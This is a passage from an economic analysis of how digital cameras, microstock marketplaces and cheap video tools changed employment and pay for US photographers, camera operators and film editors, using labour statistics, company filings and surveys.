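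Smartphones fit the timing better. They gave a camera and an internet connection to bystanders, who are often at an accident or a fire before any photographer arrives. Anderson lists mobile technology, social media and shrinking budgets among the causes. CNN cited user-generated content as a key reason for laying off photographers in 2011. In May 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed its entire photography department of 28 people.

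Surveys of news photographers worldwide show that full-time work kept declining after these cuts. The share working full-time fell from 74% in 2015 to 59% in 2018, according to the University of Stirling's *Global survey of news photographers reveals financial challenges*. Stirling's Adrian Hadland and Camilla Barnett wrote the report for the World Press Photo Foundation. About 5,200 photographers from more than 100 countries took part in the surveys over four years.

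The fall in full-time work doesn't measure lost staff jobs, because freelancers can also work full-time. The share working as freelancers, or "stringers", rose only from 24% in 2016 to 28% in 2018, so many of those who stopped working full-time must have had fewer hours of photography without calling themselves stringers. Some of the change may also come from differences in who answered each year.

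In the 2018 survey, 38% of photographers described their finances as difficult or very difficult, and almost two-thirds said someone had used their work without permission. Hadland blamed smartphones, weak respect for copyright and the struggles of traditional media companies. Employers increasingly wanted news photographers to shoot video, although 90% of the photographers preferred still pictures. Even so, more than 60% were happy or very happy in their work.

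The surveys are good evidence that news photographers' work became less secure in the 2010s. But they began about a decade after professionals had switched to digital cameras, so they cannot show how much of that insecurity began with the switch.

### From staff jobs to self-employment

News photographers are a small share of all photographers. In May 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 49,560 photographers working as employees in the United States, of whom 2,470 worked for publishers of newspapers, magazines, books and directories. Many more worked for portrait and commercial studios, and self-employed photographers outnumbered employees by about two to one.

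| | 2006 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographers | 122,000 | 147,300 | 151,200 |
| Self-employed | about 64,000 | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Employees | about 58,000 | about 47,000 | about 51,000 |

The totals come from the bureau's career guides. For 2016 and 2024, the split between employees and the self-employed comes from the bureau's percentages. For 2006, the bureau said only that more than half were self-employed, so that year's split is based on the 58,260 employees counted in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*.

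From 2006 to 2016, the number of self-employed photographers rose by more than half, while the number working as employees fell by about a fifth. Anyone who looked only at the employer survey would have concluded that the occupation was shrinking. The self-employed share has changed little since 2016.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey also shows a decline over a longer period, from 63,140 photographers in 2002 to 53,630 in May 2023, a drop of 15%. The count was lower in May 2020, at 41,600, but that figure reflects the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic as well as the longer decline.

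Cheaper equipment made it easier to start a photography business, and the internet made it easier to find clients without an agency. Companies were also hiring freelancers in place of staff photographers. Official figures do not track individuals, so they cannot show how many newly self-employed photographers were former staff and how many were amateurs who had started charging for their work.

The number of people running a photography business on the side is also uncertain. The Census Bureau counted 71,950 photography businesses without employees in 2002, more than the estimated number of self-employed photographers in 2006. The business count may be higher partly because it can include sidelines run by people with another main job.

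### How official forecasts turned out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made forecasts for photographers and lab workers several times during the switch to digital. It was too optimistic about lab workers and, on the whole, too pessimistic about photographers.

| Forecast | Expected change in jobs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lab workers, 2002–2012 | Slow growth | Photofinishing firms lost 76% of their jobs |
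| Lab workers, 2006–2016 | −45% | Photofinishing firms lost 62% of their jobs |
| Photographers, 2006–2016 | +10% | +21% |
| Photographers, 2016–2026 | −8% | +3% by 2024 |

The outcomes for lab workers are approximate because they cover photofinishing firms but not shops. They still differ enough from the forecasts to show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

In the guide with 2002 figures, the bureau expected most casual photographers to keep using film. It thought population growth and better disposable cameras would keep the labs busy, and that many consumers would not want to buy photo-editing software. Photofinishing firms had already lost 23% of their jobs in the previous two years. The forecasters knew that professionals were abandoning film, but they did not expect amateurs to follow so soon.

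The bureau forecast that photographers' jobs would fall by 8% from 2016 to 2026 because digital cameras were getting cheaper, the number of amateurs was growing and stock photographs were available online. It still expected self-employment to grow by 7%. For both forecasts to come true, the number of photographers working for an employer would have had to fall by about 40%, from 47,000 to 28,000. Instead it rose slightly, while self-employment stayed level. To match the overall forecast, the occupation would have to lose a tenth of its jobs between 2024 and 2026.

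Part of the error may lie in how the Bureau of Labor Statistics treated amateurs. Amateurs can take work from professionals, but official statistics count those who make photography a main source of work as photographers. In its guide with 2024 figures, the bureau cites the arrival of amateurs and hobbyists as a reason to expect self-employment to grow. It forecasts that total employment of photographers will rise 2% by 2034, but warns that smartphones and stock photographs may reduce demand for professionals.

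A rise in the number of photographers does not prove augmentation, because the same amount of paid work might be spread over more people. Telling the difference requires earnings data, which are reliable only for employees.

### Pay

Employed photographers earned about as much per hour in 2025 as in 2002, after inflation. The table shows hourly pay in 2025 dollars.

| Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio of 90th percentile to median |
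|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $12.60 | $20.70 | $43.00 | 2.08 |
| 2005 | $12.10 | $20.70 | $42.70 | 2.07 |
| 2018 | $12.20 | $21.00 | $47.10 | 2.25 |
| 2020 | $13.40 | $24.70 | $52.00 | 2.10 |
| 2023 | $14.50 | $20.70 | $48.60 | 2.35 |
| 2024 | $14.60 | $21.00 | $46.80 | 2.23 |
| 2025 | $14.80 | $21.50 | $44.10 | 2.06 |

The series starts with *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and ends with O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-4021.00*, which republishes the bureau's May 2025 data. The conversion uses the consumer price index.

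The pandemic probably explains the high median pay in 2020. Portrait studios, which pay less than publishers and broadcasters, lost a quarter of their jobs that year, so better-paid photographers made up a larger share of those still working. By 2023 the median was back at its 2002 level.

Wage dispersion (last column) rose for a time but was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2002, so among employees, digital cameras did not produce a lasting gap between the best-paid photographers and those in the middle. The 10th percentile wage rose most, by 18%.

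The median annual wage for employed photographers was $44,660 in May 2025. A quarter earned $36,050 or less, a quarter earned at least $62,740, and the top tenth earned at least $91,810. In 2024 the median hourly wage was $28.62 in publishing and broadcasting but $18.08 in photographic services, which includes portrait and commercial studios. A photographer who lost a newspaper job could therefore take a large pay cut even after quickly finding another staff position.

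The annual figures overstate what many photographers earn. The bureau calculates them by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, but about three in ten photographers worked part-time in 2016. Someone who earned the 2025 median hourly wage for 20 hours a week would make about $22,300 a year, half the published annual median.

These wage figures don't cover the self-employed, who are two-thirds of the occupation. The bureau noted in its guide with 2006 figures that salaried photographers tended to earn more than the self-employed, partly because more of them worked full-time. Freelancers also had to buy their own cameras. Self-employment grew over the next decade, so the average photographer's income could have fallen even though employees' hourly pay did not.

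Business receipts are a poor measure of income. The 71,950 photography businesses without employees in 2002 took in $2.05 billion, or about $28,500 each (roughly $51,000 in 2025 dollars). The owners had to pay for equipment, travel and other expenses from that. The average also doesn't distinguish a full-time professional with $80,000 in receipts from a hobbyist with $2,000. Without data on the same people's hours, expenses and other income, nobody can say whether a typical part-time photographer earned more or less after the switch to digital.

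### Work that requires being there

Portrait studios kept a much larger share of their jobs than photo labs did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* shows that employment fell 30% at portrait studios and 91% in photofinishing between 2000 and 2024. The bureau's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* shows that hours worked at portrait studios fell 22%, from 99 million to 77 million a year. No separate official series covers wedding photography, which the bureau treats as a speciality of portrait photographers.

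The timing also suggests that digital cameras did little harm to portrait work at first. Employment in the studios grew by 11% from 2000 to 2007, while professionals were giving up film. It fell during the recession that followed and kept falling through the 2010s, when many of the studios' customers had smartphones.

Rising productivity contributed to the later job losses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, output per worker in portrait studios rose by 49% from 2017 to 2022, while employment fell by 22%. These figures imply that total output grew by about 17%. People bought more portrait photography, but not enough to keep the same number of workers busy.

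A couple who want pictures of their wedding need a photographer to be there. A photographer in another country cannot compete for the job, and no existing picture will do. Digital cameras made the photographer's supplies cheaper, but a photographer could still cover only one wedding at a time. The couple also cannot repeat the day if the pictures fail, which gives them a reason to pay for experience even though guests can take pictures with their phones.

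News photographers also had to be present at the events they covered, but this did not protect their jobs. A newspaper can rarely book a photographer in advance for a fire or a plane crash, and it needs only one or two usable pictures, so a bystander's snapshot may be enough. Having to be present protects a photographer's job much more when the client needs a particular person to cover the whole event reliably than when anybody who happens to be there can supply the picture.

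Between 2000 and 2022, revenue fell after inflation at both portrait studios and commercial photography firms, but portrait studios lost more. Portrait studios with employees took in $4.6 billion in 2000 and $4.8 billion in 2022, a fall of about 40% after inflation, according to the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Photography Studios, Portrait, All Establishments, Employer Firms*. Revenue at commercial photography firms with employees went from $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion, a fall of about 15% after inflation, according to the bureau's *Total Revenue for Commercial Photography, All Establishments, Employer Firms*.

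Both series leave out photographers without employees, who may have taken much of the wedding and portrait business from larger studios. Commercial photographers also do a good deal of work that requires their presence, such as photographing an advertiser's own factory, staff or new product. But an advertiser that only needs a picture of a sunset or a handshake can license an existing one. Photographers who specialised in these general subjects faced competition from anyone with a digital camera and an internet connection, and the price of a licence fell sharply.

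## Online stock photo marketplaces: what happened to photographers' income

Between the 1990s and the early 2010s, the price of an ordinary stock photograph fell from hundreds of dollars to a few dollars. Businesses licensed many times more pictures, and hundreds of thousands of people began selling them. The total paid to photographers probably changed little, but so many more people shared it that many photographers who had lived on stock income no longer could.

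### Prices before 2000

In the early 1990s, a buyer who could not find a suitable stock picture usually had to hire a photographer, which cost more and took longer. Agencies could therefore charge high prices. They set each fee according to how the client would use the picture, a system called rights-managed licensing. In *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators*, Pickerell (2020) lists typical fees from his 1989 price guide. A quarter-page picture in a magazine with a circulation under 20,000 cost $200 alongside an article and $330 in an advertisement. A picture for a full-page advertisement in a magazine that sold more than three million copies cost $2,750. The photographer normally received half the fee.

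According to *Stock Photography* (Pickerell, 2015), photographers took stock pictures at their own expense, and many were lucky to ever license 1% of them. Agencies also chose whose work to sell. Even in 2006, Getty Images, the largest agency, accepted pictures for its main collections only from leading producers who had studied what customers wanted.

In the early 1990s, publishers began selling a cheaper product, CD-ROMs with about 300 pictures for around $300. Buyers could use the pictures as often as they liked, an arrangement called royalty-free licensing. The publishers had to print and post expensive catalogues to sell the discs, so they paid creators only 20% of revenue. Online sales later made the catalogues unnecessary, but the 20% rate stayed. Starting in about 2001, Getty raised its average royalty-free price from about $95 to $240 over two years. Many graphic designers who had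 relied on these pictures could no longer afford them.

### Open submission and subscriptions

iStockphoto started as a free site where designers shared their own pictures. It then introduced a small charge because some members uploaded many pictures while others mostly downloaded them. By 2006 it charged $1 to $5 for a basic picture and up to $40 for a very large one. Its 22,000 contributors included homemakers, students and engineers, according to the *Wired* article *The Rise of Crowdsourcing* (Howe, 2006). The trade called such sites microstock.

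Shutterstock, which opened in 2003, made subscriptions its main product. Its most popular plan let a customer download 25 pictures a day for a flat fee. Shutterstock's *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2012), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, put the average price at about $2 a picture and the lowest at 28 cents. Contributors typically received between 25 cents and $2.85 per download, depending on their past earnings and the customer's plan.

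Marketplaces profited most from subscriptions when customers used little of their allowance. A customer who paid $249 for a month and downloaded 100 pictures paid $2.49 for each, and a contributor on the lowest rate received about 25 cents of that, or a tenth. If the customer downloaded all 750 pictures the plan allowed, the price fell to 33 cents each, and the contributor still received about 25 cents, or three-quarters.

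Anyone could apply to sell on Shutterstock, but by 2012 the company had approved fewer than 40,000 of more than 375,000 contributor accounts. It also rejected about half of the pictures that approved contributors submitted. Contributors tagged each picture with about 30 keywords, so buyers could find it through a search engine without help from an agency's staff.

### Mark Harmel's lost sale

In October 2004 Claudia Menashe, a project director at the National Health Museum in Washington, needed pictures of sick people for displays about pandemics. She found the work of Mark Harmel, a freelance photographer in California who specialised in health care. Harmel offered her a nonprofit rate of $100 to $150 a picture, about half what a company would pay, and she was interested in about four. Several weeks later she told him she had found iStockphoto, and the same day she licensed 56 pictures there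 for about $1 each.

The museum spent $56 instead of $400 to $600. It bought 14 times as many pictures at around a hundredth of the price, which implies a price elasticity of demand of a little over 0.5. If every buyer had responded the same way, total spending on stock pictures would have collapsed. But the museum could already afford a few pictures at the old price, and its example doesn't account for spending by customers who had previously bought none.

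Harmel earned about $69,000 from 100 stock pictures in 2000 and $59,000 from more than 1,000 pictures in 2005. His income per picture fell from $690 to less than $59. iStockphoto can explain only a small part of that drop, because its 2005 revenue was about $6 million by Pickerell's estimate, roughly 1% of the 2006 revenue from Getty's main collections. Harmel told Howe that he could not call iStockphoto the culprit, although it had pushed prices down. Other photographers were also uploading more pictures, and his newer ones may have been harder to sell than his first hundred. He decided to focus on commissioned work.

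### Why Getty bought a much cheaper rival

Getty bought iStockphoto for $50 million in February 2006. Getty's chief executive, Jonathan Klein, told Howe that if anyone was going to cannibalise the company's business, "better it be one of your other businesses".

Until then, according to Pickerell, traditional photographers and agencies had not expected microstock to threaten them. The first pictures on the new sites were often poor, and most of the customers couldn't afford normal prices, so agencies had ignored them. Agencies had also kept their best customers when cheaper royalty-free licences arrived, and in the early 2000s these sold alongside rights-managed licences.

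The pictures on these marketplaces improved faster than expected. Many early contributors were designers, who knew what other designers needed. In 2007 iStockphoto sold 17.75 million downloads for $71.75 million, or about $4 each, while Getty's more expensive collections sold fewer than two million licences. The 2008 recession then pushed more companies to look for cheaper pictures, and some people who had lost their jobs tried to earn money by taking stock photos.

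Getty's own photographers were badly affected. Pickerell took the 2006 figures below from results Getty published while it was a public company. He estimated the later figures from the sales records of a few major photographers and his knowledge of the trade.

| Getty's rights-managed and royalty-free collections | 2006 | 2017–2020 (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1.76 million | 29.4 million |
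| Annual revenue | $634 million | under $280 million |
| Average fee per licence | $382 | about $29 |
| Annual revenue per picture | $360 | under $10 |

Getty also began offering large customers unlimited pictures for a fixed annual payment. One photographer's records included licences under these contracts for as little as 11 cents. But about 1% of licences in the 2017 records cost more than $1,000, and they brought in almost a third of the revenue.

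Pickerell calculates that a photographer's average payment per licence fell by 98.5%, from $268 in 2006 to $4.21 in 2020. This overstates the fall, because he compares a rights-managed licence, which paid the photographer 50% of the fee, with a royalty-free licence, which paid 20%. A royalty-free licence in 2006 would have paid about $58 at the 20% rate, so the like-for-like fall is about 93%. Pickerell had also spoken to photographers who had been with Getty since before 2006. Most were earning 10% or less of what they earned in 2006, even though they had added many new pictures.

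Pickerell, who founded the trade newsletter *Selling Stock*, knows the business well but is not neutral. He advises photographers on pricing and sometimes testifies as an expert witness, and the photographers he talks to are mostly long-established sellers, who have the most to lose from cheap competition. His estimate of about $80 million for Shutterstock's 2010 revenue is close to the $83.0 million the company reported. His claim that Shutterstock was earning under $2 million a year in early 2006 is harder to believe, because 24/7 Wall St. (2012) reports revenue of $30 million for 2007. Most of his estimates for iStockphoto after Getty bought it cannot be checked against company figures.

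### When supply outgrew demand

For several years, demand on Shutterstock kept up with the growing number of pictures. From the end of 2009 to the end of 2011, its library grew from 8.9 million to 17.4 million images. Annual revenue also nearly doubled between 2009 and 2011, from $61.1 million to $120.3 million. Later the library grew much faster than sales. The table covers the fourth quarter of each year, and its final column shows the quarter's revenue per image.

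| Last quarter of | Images | Downloads | Downloads per 100 images | Revenue per download | Revenue per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.4 million | 16.2 million | 93 | $2.14 | $2.00 |
| 2012 | 23.3 million | 21.4 million | 92 | $2.30 | $2.11 |
| 2013 | 32.2 million | 28.0 million | 87 | $2.43 | $2.11 |
| 2019 | 314 million | 47.7 million | 15 | $3.44 | $0.53 |
| 2020 | 360 million | 45.8 million | 13 | $3.91 | $0.50 |

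The 2011 and 2012 figures come from Shutterstock's 2012 results, and the 2013 figures come from Pickerell's *Low Slow Sales Growth For Shutterstock* (2019). The last two rows come from Shutterstock's 2019 and 2020 results.

From late 2012 to late 2019, the library grew 13.5 times larger while downloads grew only 2.2 times. Downloads per image therefore fell by 83%. Revenue per download rose by half, so revenue per image fell by somewhat less:

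(2.2 / 13.5) × 1.5 ≈ 0.25

The average image brought in a quarter of what it had seven years earlier. Still photographs probably did worse, because the revenue includes video clips, which sold at much higher prices.

Shutterstock paid contributors about 30% of revenue in 2012 and 26% in early 2019. At those rates, someone with 1,000 average images would have earned about $630 in the last quarter of 2012 and $140 in the last quarter of 2019. They would have needed about 4,500 images to earn $630 in the 2019 quarter.

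The average payment per download rose over the same period. The royalty figures in Shutterstock's filing work out to about 48 cents in 2009 and 58 cents in 2011. Selling Stock's *Shutterstock Q1 2019 Financial Results* reports payments of about $43 million on 47.2 million downloads, or 91 cents each. Contributors who had joined in 2012 therefore lost income mainly because buyers had many more pictures to choose from, although the drop from agency to microstock prices had already reduced the value of each sale.

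Pictures stay in Shutterstock's library for years, so each year's contributors also compete with everything uploaded earlier. Someone looking only at the years up to 2013 could have wrongly concluded that new demand could support all the new sellers, because sales were growing rapidly and revenue per image was steady despite a tenfold or greater price cut.

### What contributors earned

Shutterstock had about 35,000 approved contributors in 2012 and more than 750,000 in early 2019, after an 88% increase in one year. Average earnings fell as contributors joined. The company paid about $34 million in royalties in 2011, or roughly $1,000 per contributor. In 2018 it paid about $166 million, but the average was $256, according to Selling Stock's *Shutterstock 2018 Financial Results*. When Shutterstock announced that it had paid out $1 billion since it began, it had more than a million contributors,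 so the average total payout was under $1,000 each.

These averages do not describe a typical contributor. Some upload a few pictures and lose interest, while others run studios and sell through several sites. In 2018, between 3,000 and 4,000 contributors had more than 10,000 images each, and at least one had over a million. This group, fewer than 1% of contributors, therefore owned at least 12% of the library. In 2011, the five highest earners accounted for just under 4% of downloads. At the average rate, that could have earned them about $270,000 each.

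The best survey evidence comes from a doctoral thesis by Basar Hatirnaz at Yeditepe University in Istanbul. He received 400 responses from people who sold pictures through microstock sites. Pickerell (2014), in *Microstock Photography Survey Results*, reports the main findings:

| Result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Microstock provided at least 80% of monthly income | 17% |
| Microstock provided less than 40% of monthly income | 70% |
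| Microstock provided less than 10% of monthly income | 41% |
| Microstock was their only occupation | 15% |
| Earned less than $500 a month from microstock | 54% |
| Earned more than $5,000 a month from microstock | 7.5% |

The 30 highest earners together made at least $220,000 a month, while the 215 people who earned less than $500 each made under $108,000 in total.

The survey probably makes microstock look more lucrative than it was for most sellers. Pickerell does not say how Hatirnaz found the respondents, and people who had given up selling microstock would have had little reason to answer. More than 40% of respondents had over 2,000 pictures on sale, while the average Shutterstock contributor in 2018 had 392. Almost a quarter had been photographers for five years or less, yet 89% said they had sold traditional stock before the digital era. At least a tenth must therefore have given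 incompatible answers, perhaps because they misunderstood a question.

Even among these unusually committed sellers, only about one in six depended mainly on microstock. Just 10% agreed that it was an easy job at which anyone could succeed. While 37% called it economically sustainable, 29% disagreed and the rest were undecided.

### How the gains were shared

Small businesses saw the clearest gains. In 2011 the average Shutterstock customer spent about $219 and downloaded more than 100 pictures. Five years earlier, Getty's average price for one royalty-free picture was $292. Shutterstock said that more than 70% of its customers worked at companies with 20 employees or fewer, and that many had not previously had access to cheap commercial pictures. The company wrote this to attract investors, but Pickerell, whose sympathies lay with photographers, also described a huge group of customers who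 had been unable to afford traditional stock.

Existing buyers also saved a lot. If only one in a hundred of the 58.6 million pictures downloaded from Shutterstock in 2011 replaced a $292 licence, buyers saved about $170 million. That is five times what the company paid its contributors that year and more than its revenue.

It is harder to say how much of the growth came from new customers. Shutterstock attributed its rising downloads mainly to customer acquisition, and its paying users increased by 71% in 2011. Pickerell argued that most of Shutterstock's growth from 2010 to 2014 came at Getty's expense. He estimated that annual revenue at Getty's iStockphoto fell by about $155 million over those years, while Shutterstock's rose by about $250 million. Both accounts can be true, because a designer who left iStockphoto for Shutterstock was new to Shutterstock but not to the industry.

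The marketplaces also did well. Contributors received about 28 cents of each dollar that customers spent at Shutterstock in 2011, and had to pay for cameras, models and props out of that. The company spent 27 cents on sales and marketing and 26 cents on running the site and other costs, which left 19 cents of operating profit. When Shutterstock went public in 2012, investors valued it at $614 million, according to Selling Stock's *Shutterstock Raises $76.5 Million in IPO* (2012).

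Getty tried to keep more of iStockphoto's revenue. The site had steadily raised its prices, and Pickerell estimated that by 2010 it was taking in $350 million to $375 million a year from about 25 million downloads. That is about $14 or $15 per download, more than three times the 2007 average. When higher prices began to drive customers away, Getty cut non-exclusive contributors' royalties from 20% to between 15% and 19%, starting in 2011. Many of those contributors were designers who also bought pictures, and some began buying elsewhere. By 2014 iStockphoto's revenue had fallen to about $220 million.

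Some of the most successful contributors also reduced their work. Pickerell examined 430 of iStockphoto's top earners and found that nearly half had added fewer than 100 pictures in the two years to the end of 2014. About a quarter had added none or had removed some. Other people kept uploading, so there was no shortage. Getty and Shutterstock later agreed to merge, which would have given contributors fewer marketplaces to choose from. Ray (2026) reports in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* that Getty called off the deal in mid-2026 after a regulatory obstacle in Britain.

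Photographers as a group may not have lost much income. At the royalty rates Pickerell gives, Getty's main collections would have paid creators about $225 million in 2006. In 2018 Shutterstock paid $166 million, and Getty's main collections would have paid up to $56 million if they took in $280 million and paid 20%. Together that is about $222 million, almost the same as in 2006 in dollars and about a fifth less after inflation. Payments from iStockphoto, which the estimate leaves out, could make up much of the difference. The estimate is rough because Getty's royalty rates varied and the other agencies are missing, but it suggests that individual photographers' incomes fell mainly because many more people shared the money.

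Some of the newcomers gained an income that the old agencies would never have offered them. By 2012 Shutterstock had contributors in more than 125 countries, and Pickerell observed that more and more pictures came from places with a low cost of living and few other full-time jobs. A few hundred dollars a month could matter a great deal there. Other newcomers were hobbyists who would have taken pictures anyway and were happy to earn a little extra. Photographers who paid for their own models and studios could not match the newcomers' prices for long, and by 2015 even some part-timers found it hard to justify the effort.

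## Cheap video cameras and editing software: camera operators and video editors

Between about 1990 and 2015, digital camcorders, desktop editing programs and free online distribution made video far cheaper to produce and release. The number of film and video editors on US payrolls nearly doubled between 2005 and 2016. The number of camera operators fell by more than a quarter between 2005 and 2011 and then recovered. Generative video tools now do some of the work of both occupations.

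### What the equipment cost

Around 1990, a broadcast-quality video camera cost tens of thousands of dollars. Editors cut film by hand or copied shots from one tape machine to another. Avid's computer editing systems went on sale in 1989 and let editors rearrange shots without recopying the tape, but a full system also cost tens of thousands of dollars.

In 1995 Sony released the VX1000, a digital camcorder that cost about $4,000 and could transfer video directly to a computer. Apple launched the editing program Final Cut Pro in 1999 for $999 and released a rewritten version for $299 in 2011. Canon's 5D Mark II, a stills camera released in 2008 for about $2,700, also recorded high-definition video. YouTube, founded in 2005, let anyone release a video without a broadcaster, a cinema or discs.

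The price of a finished video fell much less than the price of the equipment, because clients still paid for a crew, performers, travel and editing time. There are too few records of what clients paid to estimate the price elasticity of demand.

### Employment since 2000

The table shows employees only. The earliest figures come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, the 2008 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*, and the latest, for May 2025, from Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

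| Year | Film and video editors | Camera operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 15,180 | 21,370 |
| 2005 | 15,200 | 22,530 |
| 2008 | 18,720 | 19,270 |
| 2011 | 20,730 | 16,270 |
| 2023 | 29,240 | 23,940 |
| 2025 | 25,610 | 21,550 |

Comparable figures begin only around 2000, so they don't cover the first decade of falling prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) reports 20,970 camera operators.

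Estimated employment of editors did not grow from 2002 to 2005, although professional editing software already cost less than $1,000. The 2002 estimate has a standard error of 9%, so employment could have grown modestly but could not have boomed. It rose later, reaching 29,880 by May 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2016* (2017).

Employment then stayed at about 28,000 to 29,000 in the years with available figures, until it fell 11.3% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Adobe. Jobs in film and video production fell by about 14% over the same twelve months. The May 2025 baseline therefore comes from a shrinking industry, and a later recovery or further decline may have nothing to do with AI.

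### One-person news crews

Television stations used to send a reporter, a camera operator and sometimes a sound recordist or producer to cover a story. A reporter with a light camera and a laptop could film, edit and send the report alone. KRON in San Francisco began retraining its staff to work this way in 2005, and WUSA in Washington announced a similar change in late 2008. Stations call these reporters multimedia journalists.

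Radio and television broadcasters employed 8,930 camera operators in 2002 and 6,140 in May 2011, a drop of 31%. That drop accounted for more than half of the occupation's job losses over those years. But broadcasters' employment of editors rose over the same period, from 2,580 to 2,880.

The decline continued after 2011, although a change in industry categories makes it harder to measure. In 2002, broadcasters and cable channels employed 9,650 camera operators. In May 2023, broadcasting stations employed 1,750, and a new category that combines networks, streaming services and social media companies employed 3,520, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if every job in the new category belonged to a traditional television company, the total would have fallen by 45% from 2002 to 2023.

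Local stations have few camera operators left. *Local TV news employment moves down … along with hiring* (2025), a survey by RTDNA, the association for broadcast journalists, counted about 27,000 full-time staff in 695 local television newsrooms. The 1,750 camera operators at stations work out to fewer than three per newsroom. The true number may be higher, because stations often call their camera operators photographers, and the employer survey may count some of them under that title.

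Besides switching to one-person crews, stations reduced their need for camera operators by installing robotic studio cameras, which let one operator control several at once, and by using more footage shot by bystanders. The 2008 recession also cut stations' advertising income, but the occupation as a whole had already lost 3,260 jobs between the May 2005 and May 2008 surveys. The available figures do not show how much each cause contributed to the job losses.

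A reporter who also films and edits still appears in the statistics as a reporter. As with typesetting and design, the specialist's job disappeared and people in another occupation took on the work.

### Who hired the editors

The next table divides editors by employer. Online media companies are in the second row for 2023 and under "all other employers" for earlier years.

| Employer | 2002 | 2011 | 2016 | 2023 |
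|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and video producers | 9,210 | 13,010 | 21,270 | 14,790 |
| Broadcasters, cable and streaming | 3,000 | 3,320 | 3,780 | 3,350 |
| Advertising and public relations | 220 | 390 | 450 | 2,220 |
| All other employers | 2,750 | 4,010 | 4,380 | 8,880 |

Production companies created about four-fifths of the new jobs between 2002 and 2016. Over the next seven years, the number of editors they employed fell by 30%, while the number employed by advertising agencies and other employers more than doubled, from 4,830 to 11,100. By 2023 nearly four in ten editors worked outside film, television and online media. Computer systems firms employed 750 of them, and the rest were spread thinly over many industries.

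The number of camera operators working outside film, television and online media also rose, from about 3,700 in 2011 to 9,100 in 2023. Their employers included sports teams and venues, with 620 operators, and newspaper and other publishers, with 460.

These figures show who paid the wages, not who ordered the video. A production company that makes commercials counts as a film and video producer, so advertisers were probably responsible for more of the early growth than the table suggests. Online creators are even harder to trace because many hire freelance editors, whom the employer survey leaves out.

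### More television or cheaper tools?

Government economists have attributed the growth in video jobs mainly to demand. In *So you want to be in pictures*, Zilberman (2018) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics called streaming arguably the most important factor and also cited online advertising and the sheer amount of television. Zilberman did not mention cheaper equipment.

The number of programmes fits this explanation well. American broadcast, cable and streaming services released 192 original scripted series in 2006 and 455 in 2016, according to a count that Zilberman cites. Production companies employed 8,830 editors in May 2005 and 21,270 in May 2016. Both the number of series and the number of editors grew to 2.4 times their earlier level.

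The location of the new jobs also suggests that cheap cameras and software were not the main cause. Los Angeles gained about 7,300 editing jobs between 2011 and 2016, four-fifths of the national increase. Cheap cameras and software were available everywhere, so jobs created mainly by them should have been much more widely spread. Local estimates are less precise than national ones, but an error large enough to reverse this result is unlikely.

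More television cannot explain everything, because production companies employed fewer camera operators in 2011 than in 2002, even though the number of scripted series rose by 39% between 2006 and 2011 alone. A plausible reason for the difference is that digital recording made extra footage almost free. Crews could shoot for longer without adding operators, but someone had to sort through everything they recorded. Reality shows, which record people for hours to find a few usable minutes, would have needed especially heavy editing. If so, cheap cameras helped editors by creating more work for them, even as editing software made each task faster.

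After 2016, cheaper tools better explain the growth in editing jobs. Film and television companies were cutting editors, and the growth came from agencies and ordinary companies, few of which could have justified an editing suite at 1990 prices. These employers also had a new reason to want video because their customers were watching more of it. The media agency Zenith forecast that people worldwide would watch 47 minutes of online video a day in 2017, up from 40 minutes in 2016. A small company needed both an online audience and affordable equipment before it would hire someone to make videos.

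Streaming and online advertising also depended on cheap distribution, so the two explanations overlap. Editors gained when new channels and platforms needed far more video than before. Cheaper cameras and editing software did not produce a hiring boom by themselves, and the employment data don't show that a further price cut would bring another increase of that size.

### Pay

Between 2002 and 2025, median pay after inflation rose 28% for camera operators and 10% for editors. The table shows annual pay in 2025 dollars.

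| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio of 90th percentile to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors, 2002 | $35,900 | $68,500 | $139,700 | 2.04 |
| Editors, 2011 | $37,700 | $75,800 | $180,700 | 2.38 |
| Editors, 2016 | $37,100 | $84,200 | $217,700 | 2.59 |
| Editors, 2024 | $40,200 | $72,900 | $149,800 | 2.06 |
| Camera operators, 2002 | $26,300 | $58,600 | $116,500 | 1.99 |
| Camera operators, 2011 | $28,300 | $57,500 | $125,800 | 2.19 |
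| Camera operators, 2025 | $38,500 | $75,000 | $135,200 | 1.80 |

The 2024 row uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Film and Video Editors and Camera Operators*, and the 2025 percentiles for camera operators come from Wagedex's *Camera Operators, Television, Video, and Film*. In May 2025 the median wage was $75,420 for editors and $74,990 for camera operators.

Wage dispersion among editors grew until 2016 and then returned to its 2002 level. Bessen's theory, in which the most skilled workers learn a new tool first, could explain the increase, but the changing location of the work explains both the increase and the reversal. Editors in Los Angeles earned $107,740 on average in 2016, about 30% more than editors nationally, and their number had more than doubled in the previous five years. By 2023 it had fallen from 12,050 to 7,710, even though the 2023 figure covers a larger area.

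The newer employers pay less. In 2024, median pay for editors was $76,950 in the film and video industry and $61,140 in professional, scientific and technical services, which include advertising. The gap was wider for camera operators, whose medians were $94,960 and $64,090. So an editor who moved from a television series to a company's marketing videos would usually have taken a pay cut, though the total number of employed editors would not have changed.

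### Assistants and first jobs

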